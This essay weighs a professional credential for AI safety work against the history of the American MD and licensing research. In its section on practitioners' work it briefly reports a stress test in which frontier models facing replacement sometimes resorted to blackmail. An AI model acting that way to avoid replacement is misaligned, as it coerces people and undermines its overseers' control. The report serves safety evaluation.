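# A professional degree or licence for AI safety: what the MD and JD show about raising entry standards

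## What is a professional credential, and what would one for AI safety certify?

A professional credential is formal evidence that a person has met some standard for doing a kind of work. The best-known American examples are in medicine and law. A physician usually holds a Doctor of Medicine degree (MD) and a lawyer a Juris Doctor (JD), and each also needs permission from a state to practise. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have no degree of their own and no licensing board that admits or removes them, though some people in the field and some legislators would like to introduce such credentials.

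Officials and employers use the same words for different kinds of credential, which causes confusion. A degree is an award from a university for completing a course of study. A professional doctorate is a degree with "doctor" in its title that prepares people to practise an occupation and usually requires no research thesis. The MD and JD are professional doctorates, but the PhD is not, since it is based on original research. Accreditation is approval of a school, course or organisation rather than a person. Certification is a statement by a public or private body that a person has met its standard, and people without it may still do the work. Registration is entry on an official list. In its simplest form, a worker gives the state a name, an address and a description of services, with no proof of training. A licence is permission from the state to do work that is illegal without it.

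To tell a licence from a certification, it is more useful to look at what happens to someone who does the work without the credential than at who issues it. Some authorities do sort credentials by issuer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, counts a credential from a private body as a certification and one from a government agency as a licence. The Federation of State Massage Therapy Boards, in *Licensure Versus Certification* (2023), draws much the same line between government regulation and self-regulation, in which the members of an occupation set and enforce its rules. But states also issue certifications, and some of them work as licences. The National Governors Association, in *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who cannot provide certain services in a federally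 regulated nursing facility without the certificate.

Licences are common in the United States, though one for AI safety would be new. In 2024, 21.5% of American wage and salary workers held a licence, while 2.4% held only a certification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### One physician's path

An American who wants to become a physician normally finishes an undergraduate degree and then enters medical school. The school needs accreditation from the Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which the American Medical Association and the Association of American Medical Colleges sponsor. The school's faculty teaches and examines the student, usually for four years, and the university then awards the MD, which does not itself give the holder the right to treat patients independently.

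The student also takes the United States Medical Licensing Examination, a national test in three steps. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners, both private non-profit bodies, own it. After graduation, the student enters residency, a period of paid and supervised practice that lasts three to seven years in most specialties. Teaching hospitals choose the residents, and another private body, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, approves the programmes. A state medical board grants the licence, in many states after a single year of residency. Most physicians also seek certification in a specialty from a private board. The law does not require this, but the National Governors Association notes that employers value it.

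So the state makes the final decision, but schools, examiners and accreditors have already decided most of what it checks, and physicians have a large part in those bodies. Physicians also fill most seats on the typical medical board. Anyone who proposes "a licence like a doctor's" for another field is proposing this whole system, or has to say which parts to leave out.

A lawyer's path is shorter and includes no residency. Most states require a JD from a law school accredited by the American Bar Association, a bar examination and a review of the applicant's character. The state's highest court usually controls admission.

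### Protecting a title and protecting the work

A law can reserve the name of an occupation or the work itself. Since April 2026, for example, only people licensed by British Columbia's College of Health and Care Professionals may call themselves dietitians, occupational therapists or speech-language pathologists, as the college explains in *From the Practice Advisors* (2026). On its own, such a rule does not stop unlicensed people from giving dietary advice, provided they do not call themselves dietitians. Protection of practice goes further and makes it unlawful for unlicensed people to do the work, whatever they call themselves.

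| Credential | Does it reserve a title? | Must a person have it to do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Only the degree's own letters | Only where a licensing law demands it |
| Certification | Yes | No |
| Registration | No | Often |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |

The difference affects competition. Where the law protects only a title, clients can still hire someone without it if they think the credential is not worth its price, so the credential keeps its value only if it gives them useful information. Practice protection removes that choice, which is a gain if clients cannot judge quality and mistakes harm third parties, but a loss if the excluded people would have done the work just as well.

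### How occupations become professions

*The Professionalization of Everyone?* (Wilensky, 1964) gives the standard sociological account of how occupations gain such protections. It examines the history of eighteen occupations and finds a typical sequence. People begin to do the work full time. Some of them set up training schools, which eventually become attached to universities. Practitioners then form an association, which campaigns for legal protection, generally a licence, or a protected title if it cannot define the work clearly. Finally, the association adopts a formal code of ethics.

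The order is a tendency, and medicine departed from it. The American Medical Association adopted a code of ethics in 1847, decades before the modern wave of state licensing laws. Wilensky also thought that licences and certificates were poor signs of a true profession, and he put more weight on autonomous expertise and an ideal of service. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) recalled suggesting that future occupations would mix professional and bureaucratic elements. That seems to fit AI safety, where many practitioners work for the companies whose products they test.

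On this scheme, AI safety has reached the stage of full-time work and has begun to build training programmes. It has no licence, no binding code of ethics, and no association that can speak for its practitioners as a bar association does for lawyers. The sequence does not show whether the remaining steps would benefit anyone outside the field, since an association would campaign for a licence whether it wanted to protect the public or its own members.

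### What AI safety practitioners do

AI safety practice is paid work to find, measure or reduce the risk that an AI system causes serious harm. It includes evaluation (measuring what a system can do and tends to do), red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to expose its weaknesses), safety engineering and auditing. The AI developer Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship whose past projects give a concrete idea of the work:

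- Fellows stress-tested 16 frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the time, in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When a model faced replacement or a conflict between goals, it sometimes resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail.
- One fellow developed a defence against jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The method blocks a whole class of attacks after its operators have seen only a handful of examples, and it became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's own products.
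- Others built a tool that traces part of the internal computation by which a language model arrives at a particular output, and released it so that outside researchers could use it.

These jobs share a label but require different skills. The stress test takes skill in designing experiments, the jailbreak defence takes security engineering, and the tracing tool takes a good deal of mathematics. MATS Research, which trains people for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety research and building safeguards into finished products are separate roles at the large developers. The engineers who build safeguards have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and they learn to do this mostly inside the companies.

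Job advertisements show the same spread. Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security postings on one widely used job board. Research was among the main skills in 43% of them, policy in 24% and software engineering in 21%. At the AI companies, information security was the most common, at 49%, compared with 37% for research. Public institutions most often wanted policy skills. These percentages are rough, because postings were tagged only with their main skills and many jobs never appear on a public board. Still, it would be hard to write a single examination for everyone in these jobs.

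Nebraska's guidance, which the National Governors Association quotes, treats a licence as most appropriate when four conditions hold: the potential harm to the public is large enough, practitioners work independently and nobody can closely supervise them, the work has a clear boundary, and it does not consist mainly of things anyone may do. The potential for harm is the strongest argument for licensing AI safety work. The boundary of the work is much less clear, and most practitioners work in teams under an employer.

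*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes certifying a person from certifying a product, a process or an organisation. A certified evaluator can still run a poor evaluation if the employer allows only two days for it or withholds access to the model. A medical licence attaches to a person who largely controls the treatment, whereas an AI evaluator has much less control over the evaluation.

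### How people enter the work today

The three main routes into AI safety work are a research degree, a fellowship, and direct hiring by a laboratory or other employer, and many people combine them. People who wanted to do technical research used to be advised to get a PhD in machine learning. A PhD still helps, but Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need one, or any earlier machine-learning experience or published papers. More than 200 people have gone through that programme since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts then joined the company full time.

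The MATS fellowship, run by MATS Research, has equally open eligibility rules. Its Summer 2026 programme was open to applicants of any background aged 18 or over, and placed 120 fellows with about 100 mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. But it is very selective. About 2,200 people applied, according to a MATS analysis of its own admissions, so between 5% and 6% were accepted. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants, scoring rubrics cut the rest to around 600, and the mentors ranked those who remained.

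In 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was greater research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three all concern being known and vouched for, and together they received 75 mentions, more than twice the number for skill. The data include only alumni who chose to respond, and self-reports are weak evidence about causes, but a short fellowship already seems to work partly as training and partly as a credential.

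Employers interviewed by MATS Research said the strongest signal in hiring was a recommendation from a trusted person who had worked directly with the candidate. It outweighed formal credentials, interviews and even publications. Recommendations mattered so much because senior people were scarce, and a bad hire is especially harmful to an organisation that cannot supervise beginners. Some interviewees wanted mentors to give a structured evaluation at the end of a fellowship, covering qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence. This would be close to a private certification.

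Entry requirements are lower outside technical research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship can be enough for many other posts. Even so, *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy and other fields described the move into AI safety as the most complicated of their careers.

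AI safety already has an informal entry standard, which differs between employers and favours people who have worked with someone well known. A formal credential might shut out capable people who lack the time or money to earn it, but it might also let in capable people who lack connections. Which effect is larger depends on the credential's design, and a fair assessment has to compare the credential with the current arrangement, which is far from open competition.

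### Degrees in AI safety

Universities award doctorates in AI safety, but these are research degrees. The clearest case is the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*, which ends in a thesis of 80,000 words. Applicants normally need a first-class degree, or an upper second and a master's, though the university will consider relevant work experience instead. The course takes four years full time. The first six months include a good deal of teaching, and students later spend time with a company or public body. The first cohort started in September 2024, and the university's *SAINTS CDT* page for applicants gives a target of about 12 students a year and 60 in all. Graduates receive a PhD, but no separate master's degree or licence to practise.

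Besides York, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which the UK's public research funder supported, offered a four-year PhD. The programme emphasised symbolic methods, in which researchers write explicit rules that they can check by logic. King's College London has built a doctoral programme in safe, trusted and responsible AI on that experience.

There are fewer options below the doctorate. The University of Florida is developing a two-year Master of Science in AI Safety, which *Education* describes as three graduate certificates of three courses each and a final project with industry. The AI Evaluation Programme, a short course in Spain for graduates and professionals, is presented as a foundation for the first master's degree in AI evaluation and safety. There are also private certificates, mostly in AI governance, which the IAPP wants to turn into a profession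 (*The time to professionalize AI governance is now*).

Professional doctorates in AI also exist, but they serve a different purpose. George Washington University awards a Doctor of Engineering in AI and machine learning, which combines set courses with 24 credits of applied research. The online university OPIT has created a professional doctorate in applied AI for people who want to use AI in companies and institutions. FE News reports that the programme admits people with a master's degree in science or engineering, and people with a master's in another field and five years of relevant experience. No university appears to offer a professional doctorate in AI safety. Creating an "MD for AI safety" would mean building the degree from scratch, along with the kind of accreditor, examination and supervised practice that give the MD its authority.

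### Two hypotheses and how to test them

The case for a credential is that people who buy or regulate an AI system can hardly tell how thoroughly anyone tested it. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for such features, which only people with inside information can identify. The standards hypothesis is that a credential would improve AI safety work by keeping out people who cannot do it, getting the rest to train, and showing outsiders whom to trust. The protection hypothesis is that it would mainly benefit the people and firms already in the field by reducing the number of their competitors.

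The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *A Comparison of State Occupational Licensure Requirements and Processes* says that careful licensing protects health and safety, but warns that licensing can also shield licence holders from competition. As evidence of the benefits, it reports that accountants in states requiring at least three years of experience are 26 to 36 percent more likely to have taken further training while in the same job. This modestly supports the standards hypothesis, since the figure measures training and not whether the accounts were more accurate.

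Better evidence would come from measuring results. In older occupations, researchers can check whether errors, injuries or complaints fell in states that raised their entry standard, compared with states that did not. In AI safety, an experimenter could plant known faults in a model and see whether credentialed evaluators find more of them than uncredentialed people with similar experience. Cihon and colleagues identify two ways a certificate can fail such tests. It may go to people who do not meet its criteria, or its holders may meet criteria that have little to do with the goal. An examination on the vocabulary of AI governance, for instance, might be run honestly and still not show whether those who pass can catch a deceptive model.

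If fees and pay rose and the number of entrants fell, but the work did not improve, that would be evidence for the protection hypothesis. Higher fees alone would not be enough, since better work may cost more. Grandfathering, which exempts incumbents from a new standard, is stronger evidence, because we would expect a standard that is necessary for safety to apply to the people doing most of the work. A short exemption, however, may just be a way to avoid a sudden shortage. Credential inflation, a rise in the required degree without a matching change in the job or in how well people do it, would also support the hypothesis. The fact that incumbents wrote the standard is weaker evidence, because in a young field few other people would know what to put in it.

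Both hypotheses could be true, since a licence might raise the average quality of AI safety work and also enrich those who already do it. In that case, the important question is whether a weaker instrument, such as voluntary certification, would bring most of the improvement without barring uncertified people from the field.

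## How did the American MD come to control entry to medicine?

For about sixty years after its founding in 1847, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked medical schools to raise their standards voluntarily, and few did. Most of the weak schools improved or closed only when state licensing boards began to refuse graduates of schools that the profession had judged inadequate. The MD came to control entry through this combination of the profession's judgement and the states' licensing power, which developed between about 1880 and 1930.

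### A degree that guaranteed little

In the eighteenth century most American doctors learned by apprenticeship. The first medical school opened in Philadelphia in 1765 to supplement that training. *Abraham Flexner and the reform of American medical education to 1915* (Schmotzer, 1979) describes how its standards soon fell. The school at first awarded a bachelor's degree in medicine and kept the doctorate for people who had held the lower degree for three years and could defend a thesis. Between 1780 and 1791 the University of Pennsylvania graduated 67 bachelors and only six doctors, because the higher degree did little for a doctor's earnings. In 1792 the university abolished the bachelor's degree and made the doctorate easier to get, so the MD became the ordinary qualification and lost most of what had set it apart.

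Commercial schools then pushed standards lower. Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical training, traced this decline in his famous survey, *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910), to a school that opened in Baltimore early in the nineteenth century. Its teachers ran it as a private venture, though it was nominally the medical department of a university that barely existed. Unlike London's independent medical schools, American schools could award degrees and give graduates the right to practise. Twenty-six new American schools opened between 1810 and 1840, and another 47 by 1876.

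A typical medical school belonged to its six or eight professors, who split the student fees left after expenses. It needed little more than a lecture hall, which could be a floor above the corner drugstore, according to the encyclopedia article *Medical Education*. Professors also earned consultation fees when former students sent them difficult cases, so professorships had a market price. Flexner tells of a man in Louisville who agreed to pay $3,000 for the combined chair of physiology and gynaecology. When the school divided the chair and offered him physiology, he objected that the valuable referrals came with gynaecology.

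For most of the nineteenth century, the MD course was two terms of 16 to 20 weeks, and students heard the same lectures in both. Many schools had no access to a hospital. Professors had little reason to fail anyone who had paid, and the examinations were short, oral and secret. Even at Harvard, a candidate at one time passed if five of nine professors voted for him.

The law did little to correct this. Some states had licensed physicians early on, but legislatures repealed or weakened many of these laws in the decades before the Civil War, when many people saw licences as privileges for a favoured few. One case listed in *Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation* is Connecticut, where the repeal came during the Thomsonian movement, whose followers preferred herbal remedies to regular doctors. *A Review of the Relations between the State and the Medical Profession*, an older account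 by a New York physician, blames the spread of democratic ideas but also defends the low standards on practical grounds, arguing that new settlements needed medical care and a man who knew a little was often more use to them than nobody.

No board examined graduates, so the diploma itself served as a licence. The people who decided whether a student was fit to practise also collected his fees.

### Why voluntary reform failed

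Early attempts to raise standards at American medical schools failed. In 1827 delegates from medical schools and societies met in Northampton, Massachusetts, and agreed to lengthen the course and require some Latin and natural philosophy for admission. Yale's medical school even got these changes passed into law, but the other schools did not follow, and Yale backed down. The Medical College of Georgia proposed joint action in 1835, also without success.

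The AMA grew out of the next attempt. Its founders wanted every school to require a decent preliminary education and apply the same standard for the MD. In *AMA and medical education*, Rohack (2004), then chair of the AMA's board of trustees, notes that the association's first committee dealt with education. He concedes that the AMA's standards remained largely theoretical, because states controlled licensing and the AMA had no formal working relations with the state and county medical societies.

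Competition for students made it hard for any one school to raise its standards. If a school added a year and turned away applicants who had not finished high school, its students would pay more and spend longer without an income, but leave with the same title and right to practise as graduates of a cheaper school nearby. Most applicants would choose the cheaper school, and the reformers would lose their fees. Schmotzer found that competition had already shortened courses in this way. They began at seven to nine months a year, but students flocked to the shortest ones and the average fell to four or five months.

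Henry Bigelow, a professor of surgery at Harvard, said in 1871 that "no successful school has thought proper to risk large existing classes" for a more thorough education. According to *Medical Education in the United States* (1918), some schools competed openly for students and paid solicitors a commission for each one they enrolled.

A few schools raised their standards alone. A Chicago school introduced a three-year graded course in 1859, and Harvard began a long series of reforms in the early 1870s. The Johns Hopkins medical school opened in Baltimore in 1893 and required a bachelor's degree from the start. But Hopkins had an endowment and its own hospital. By 1909 its fees brought in about $60,000, while its budget was over $102,000, excluding clinical teachers' salaries. Nearly half of American medical schools at that time had a total income below $10,000, and most of those depended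 on fees, so they could not afford to copy Hopkins.

In 1888, four decades after the AMA's founding, its president was still proposing that the association take charge of standards for medical education, according to the meeting report *American Medical Association*. In 1904 only four medical schools required any college work for admission, and only 20 to 25 percent actually required four years of high school. Voluntary reform had produced a few excellent schools, but the bad ones survived because their degrees were still enough to practise medicine.

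### New licensing laws and *Dent v. West Virginia*

States began to pass new licensing laws in the 1870s. *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* (Chaudhry and Johnson, 2012) cites a review that found that 23 states required an examination or offered one as a route to a licence between 1867 and 1895. Many of these laws also accepted a diploma, which raised the question of which schools' diplomas should count.

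West Virginia's medical licensing law of 1882 later became the most important. It allowed three groups to practise: graduates of a "reputable" medical college, people who had practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881, and people who passed an examination by the State Board of Health. Anyone else who practised risked a fine or jail. A physician named Dent had practised in the town of Newburg since 1876 and held a diploma from an eclectic college in Cincinnati. The eclectics were a medical sect that relied heavily on plant remedies. The board returned his diploma because its members did not consider the college reputable, and he had practised for only about five of the ten years required. He kept practising without a certificate, and a court fined him $50.

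Dent argued that the state had taken away his practice, which was a kind of property, without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Dent v. West Virginia* in January 1889. It held that a state may set requirements as strict as it likes, provided they are appropriate to the profession and people can meet them by reasonable study. Its main reason was that almost anyone may need a doctor but few can judge whether one is competent, so the public has to rely on the licence.

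Supporters of an AI safety credential now make the same argument about hidden quality. However, the Court's test did not require West Virginia to show that graduates of reputable colleges treated patients better. The law's large grandfathering clause also let a man with ten years in practice carry on without a diploma, while Dent, who had a diploma and six years of practice when the law passed, had to pass an examination or stop practising.

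According to a book extract on the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, the ruling gave constitutional approval to a new legal profession, that of the licensed physician. The word "reputable" mattered most to medical schools, because a board that could decide which colleges were reputable could make a college's degree worthless in its state.

For two decades most boards made little use of this power. Chaudhry and Johnson report that in 1904 only ten states required a high school diploma for a medical licence, and none required college work. The typical board had one executive officer, often without a stenographer, and could hardly inspect schools in other states. Some boards were made up of political appointees, and others did not want to antagonise local schools. The medical sects had won their own boards in several states, so by 1910 there were 82 boards in 49 states and territories.

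Examinations did not solve the problem either. Most boards relied on written papers, and publishers sold books of past questions with answers. Flexner reported that in 1906 the Chicago school with the best state board results was also the worst in the city. It had no entrance requirement, no laboratory teaching and no hospital connection. The Navy, whose tests were harder and included some practical work, failed 46 percent of the qualified doctors who applied to its medical corps between 1900 and 1909.

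### The AMA inspects the schools

In 1900 the AMA was in a poor position to help, with about 8,000 members in a country of some 110,000 doctors. In 1901 it reorganised as a federation, in which physicians joined through their local societies and state societies sent delegates to a national assembly. This gave it connections in the state capitals, where licensing laws were made.

In 1904 the AMA created a permanent Council on Medical Education, which published a standard for medical schools in 1905. The standard called for some education before medical school and five years of training, including bedside teaching and a year as a hospital intern. The Council then inspected every medical school in the country. *The Revisions of the First Autobiography of AT Still*, a study of the founder of osteopathy, reports that the Council approved 82 of 160 schools. That article dates the inspections to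 1904, but Rohack's date of 1906 fits better, since the Council had no published standard to apply before 1905.

The Council did not publish its judgements on individual schools. Many AMA members had trained or taught at the schools that failed, and the association could not easily condemn them while it was trying to recruit the rest of the profession. The association also had an obvious interest in closing schools, because fewer schools would mean fewer competitors. In 1908 the Council asked the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, a philanthropy set up to benefit college teachers, to do its own survey. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* says that the Council wanted to promote its reforms and speed up the closure of weak schools.

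### What Flexner reported

The Foundation gave the job to Flexner, who visited 155 schools in the United States and Canada, including eight that taught osteopathy. His work was not fully independent of the AMA's, since the Council's secretary helped him and the Foundation checked his details against the Council's inspection records. But the report was issued by an outside body, and it described each school by name.

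At the National Medical University in Chicago, Flexner asked repeatedly to see the dissecting room and was eventually shown a dirty, unused room containing a decaying corpse. It was April, and nobody had dissected anything since classes began in October. The school's "hospital" was its top floor, which held two patients.

He gave as much attention to admissions, where he found that schools evaded their own rules by accepting an "equivalent" of high school graduation. Only a little over half of the 151 first-year students at Tufts had credentials that met the school's stated standard. Another 38 had entered through a special examination of six papers, and applicants who passed three could start on condition that they made up the rest. In Illinois, students without a diploma visited an examiner in the evening and talked for between half an hour and two hours, rarely doing any writing. The examiners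 had given up written tests because almost everyone failed them.

Flexner wanted far fewer schools, attached to universities and with proper laboratories and hospitals. He looked to the state boards to bring this about because he did not expect the schools to do it by agreement. When one school raised its standard, he argued, its own graduates improved, but the low-grade schools kept producing doctors and might even gain students. He wanted the boards to require students to finish high school before starting medicine, refuse to examine graduates of plainly bad schools, and test applicants on real patients. "The power to examine is the power to destroy," he wrote. Only six of the 82 boards had yet announced that they would require any college work.

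### How private grades acquired legal force

The Council had meanwhile developed a grading system. Class A schools were satisfactory, Class B schools could be saved by improvements, and Class C schools needed complete reorganisation. Schools owned by their own teachers went into Class C automatically. *Our Contemporaries* (1914) records that in August 1913 the Council put 22 of the country's 106 schools in a top grade, A plus, and 33 in Class A. Chaudhry and Johnson count 23 Class C schools in the same year.

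The grades were only a private association's opinion until state boards used them to choose whose graduates to examine. In 1912 the boards formed the Federation of State Medical Boards, a voluntary body with no permanent office or paid staff. It reported a balance of $250 in 1913, so it could not have inspected a hundred schools. It accepted the AMA's ratings as authoritative, according to the University of Houston's *The Flexner Report*. Where a legislature had told its board to recognise good schools, the AMA's grades therefore took legal effect, although no legislature had voted on them.

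Chaudhry and Johnson, who draw on the state boards' annual statistics, report that only 31 schools had the recognition of every board in 1914, and that 70 had it by 1927. Popular histories often say that within four years of Flexner's report, 31 states refused to license new graduates of Class C schools, but Chaudhry and Johnson do not give that figure in their account of these years. Whatever the exact number of states, students had every reason to avoid a school whose degree would not qualify them for a licence in much of the country, and schools that depended on fees could not survive without students.

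The boards did not always defer to the AMA. In 1913 the AMA gave Tufts a Class A rating. The next year Pennsylvania's board told Tufts that it would stop examining the school's graduates unless Tufts stopped admitting students "on condition". A single state could thus put pressure on a school in another state, something the AMA had failed to do by persuasion.

Entry requirements rose quickly. By 1929, 43 states demanded one or two years of college on top of a high school diploma, and 14 also demanded a year's hospital internship. The number of schools fell over the same period:

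| Year | Medical schools in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 160 | *Medical Education in the United States* |
| 1904 | 161 | Schmotzer |
| 1906 | 160 | Rohack |
| 1910 | 133 | Chaudhry and Johnson |
| 1913 | 106 | *Our Contemporaries* |
| 1932 | 65 (approved schools only) | Chaudhry and Johnson |

These counts come from different compilers, who may not have treated partial courses and sectarian schools alike, so small differences mean little.

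### How much did Flexner cause?

Rohack writes that Flexner's report triggered massive reform, and many histories date the start of reform to 1910. Schmotzer argues instead that reform began soon after 1900, and that advances in medical science caused it and the AMA kept it going. He compared the pace of reform before and after the report, worked through the archives of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, and found little evidence that Flexner had changed the course of reform.

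The school counts mostly support Schmotzer on timing. The total barely changed between 1900 and 1906, then fell by 27 in the four years before the report (about seven closures or mergers a year) and by another 27 in the three years after it (about nine a year). Homeopathy, the medical sect with the most schools, was also already declining. It had 22 schools in 1900 and 15 by the time Flexner wrote, and its enrolment had dropped by almost half.

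But Flexner may also have caused some of the closures before 1910. Henry Pritchett, the Carnegie Foundation's president, wrote in his introduction to Flexner's report that several colleges had shut their medical departments during the survey, and that rival schools had merged. A school that expected a bad review had a reason to close or merge before the report appeared. A steady rate of closure also doesn't show that the report had no effect, since the weakest schools presumably went first and later ones may have been harder to close.

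Statistical analysis of the closures suggests that a school's chance of failing depended on its AMA rating, Flexner's assessment, the state's system of regulation and the school's own characteristics. The boards could close a bad school just by refusing to recognise it, but improving the schools that survived also required money. When the Foundation reprinted the report in the 1970s, it credited the advances in medical training to Flexner together with large grants from the General Education Board, a Rockefeller philanthropy, and other donors.

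Flexner's main contribution was probably publicity. The Council had reached much the same conclusions four years earlier but kept them private. After 1910, a licensing board that wanted to reject a school could point to a published account by someone who was not competing with the school's graduates. This made an existing process faster and easier to defend.

### Which link did the work?

The cost of laboratories ruined commercial medical schools once the schools could no longer operate without them, and whether a school needed laboratories seems to have depended on the law. Flexner thought that nothing had discredited the commercial schools more than the fact that they were no longer profitable. Yet the osteopathic schools were still doing good business. Eight of them collected about $200,000 a year in fees without employing one full-time teacher. Several states licensed osteopaths under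 easier rules, and Minnesota gave them a separate board just after it had tightened the law for everyone else. Cheap teaching could evidently still be profitable where the law accepted the graduates.

Selection moved to a stage before the licensing examination, when schools decided whom to admit and the AMA decided which schools to approve. If the examination had been the main barrier, failures should have risen with standards. Chaudhry and Johnson report that the national pass rate instead climbed from around 80 percent in 1904–1914 to between 90 and 94 percent in 1925–1932, and that by 1932 about half of the boards failed nobody. By then nearly 94 percent of new licence holders came from approved schools.

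The AMA's low opinion of a school had no force where a licensing board ignored it, as a scandal in the 1920s showed. The Kansas City College of Medicine and Surgery in effect sold degrees. In 1923 a *St. Louis Star* investigation followed some of its graduates to Connecticut, where a separate board licensed eclectic physicians. That board's examination papers had reached the school in advance. Connecticut revoked 175 licences and replaced the eclectic board, but Arkansas's eclectic board went on licensing the school's graduates well after the story broke.

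Even a voluntary certificate gained much of its value from the licence. In 1915 reformers founded the National Board of Medical Examiners, which offered a six-day examination with laboratory work and real patients that was at least as demanding as any state's requirements. Of the first 32 applicants, only half had the necessary education, and five of the ten who turned up passed. Doctors had a practical reason to take the examination because state boards began to accept it in place of their own, 12 within a year and 31 by 1925.

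The degree raised standards once a licence required a degree from a school that the profession had approved. For decades before that, the AMA and the state boards had worked separately, with poor results. The AMA could identify bad schools but could not stop their graduates from practising, and the boards, which had that power, knew too little about the schools.

The arrangement also gave physicians great influence over the number of their future competitors. Rohack presents it as an achievement that physicians, rather than "bureaucrats or legislators", set the standards of their profession. Some reformers openly wanted fewer doctors as well as better ones. Pritchett complained that the United States had four or five times as many physicians per head as Germany, and that a town of two thousand people typically had five to eight where two good ones would do. He thought admission standards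 should limit entrants to roughly the number society needed. According to the Council's figures in TIME's *School Statistics*, the number of medical students fell from 28,142 in 1904 to 12,930 in 1919, and had recovered only to 17,728 by 1924.

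## Did higher entry standards make medicine better, and who was shut out?

American medical schools produced 5,700 graduates in 1906 and 2,700 in 1921. Death rates fell in the same decades, but water and milk were also becoming cleaner and surgery safer, so stricter entry may not have been the cause. To isolate the effect of stricter entry, economists have compared states that tightened their rules, or counties near schools that closed, with places where this had not happened. The best of this work suggests that keeping out badly trained practitioners saved lives. The reforms also closed most of the schools that trained Black doctors and reduced the share of women in the profession for half a century.

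### Did licensing laws reduce deaths?

Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, scored each state's medical licensing law from 0 to 7, with one point for each of these requirements:

- a licensing law of any kind
- a state board
- an examination
- two years of college before medical school
- a four-year medical degree
- a hospital internship
- basic science

They then compared the scores with death rates in 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930, allowing for fixed differences between states and for income, urbanisation and doctors per head.

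To separate the effect of licensing from other influences, Law and Kim mainly compared different causes of death. Doctors of the time could do nothing about cancer, but a competent one could handle a difficult birth or remove an appendix. Better doctors should therefore have reduced some kinds of death but not others. For each extra requirement, they found about 8 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 infants, one fewer maternal death per 1,000 live births, and 1.8 fewer appendicitis deaths per 100,000 people. Cancer deaths and overall mortality did not change significantly.

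Appendicitis is the most convincing case, because it strikes more or less at random and has little to do with clean water. But surgery was also improving nationally while most states were tightening their laws, and the 2004 analysis did not account for changes common to all states. According to *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020), the version that Law and Kim published in 2005 did account for them, but the finding on maternal deaths still rested on only two years of data, 1920 and 1930.

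Two other results from 2004 cast some doubt on the view that licensing made doctors better. Doctors could treat diabetes effectively with insulin from 1922, yet states with stricter laws did not have significantly fewer diabetes deaths. The estimated reduction in maternal deaths also looks too large to credit to a single licensing requirement. It is one death per 1,000 births, or about 16 percent of the average maternal death rate between 1900 and 1940.

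### The evidence from midwives

Anderson and colleagues have stronger evidence, though it concerns midwives. In the early twentieth century most American women gave birth at home, with either a doctor or a midwife in sole charge. Deaths in childbirth therefore depended closely on one person's skill, as they rarely do in a modern hospital. Midwifery had also been largely unregulated, but between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require a licence. These laws therefore show what happens when a government imposes a first entry standard.

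The researchers used difference-in-differences, which meant taking the change in maternal deaths in states that introduced a licence and subtracting the change over the same years in states that had not. National advances, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937, affected both groups, so their effects largely cancel out. Across 1,296 state-years, licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. The estimate barely changed when the researchers allowed for demographic differences, other health laws, water and milk quality, and a separate long-term trend in each state.

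They also looked for signs that something else was responsible:

- Maternal deaths did not start to fall faster in the years before a state passed its law.
- Deaths from tetanus, and from blood infections unconnected with childbirth, did not fall when midwives needed a licence. They should have fallen if antiseptic practice was simply improving everywhere in those states.
- States with licensing did not move births into hospitals any faster, judging by the number of hospital cots.
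- Doctors and midwives sometimes hid maternal deaths under other causes, but deaths from the likeliest of these, such as peritonitis, did not rise.

Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If licensing did not change that share, a fall of about 7 percent in all maternal deaths means a fall of about 18 percent among the women midwives attended. Anderson and colleagues call the unchanged share a strong assumption. They could not count the untrained neighbours and relatives who delivered babies, so they do not know how many the laws drove out.

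Most of these licences required little. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the law, a midwife could qualify through basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even the least demanding laws reduced maternal deaths by about 5 percent. Also requiring an examination had no measurable further effect. Requiring a diploma from a midwifery school may have reduced deaths further, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. This is good evidence for a short course in hygiene and recognising danger, but little evidence for a long degree.

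The campaign for the licensing laws came partly from doctors, who competed with midwives. Doctors blamed midwives for childbed fever, and many wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often when a doctor attended them than when a trained midwife did. Doctors used forceps too freely and carried infection from their other patients. The licences still saved lives, so the motives of a standard's supporters are a poor guide to its effects.

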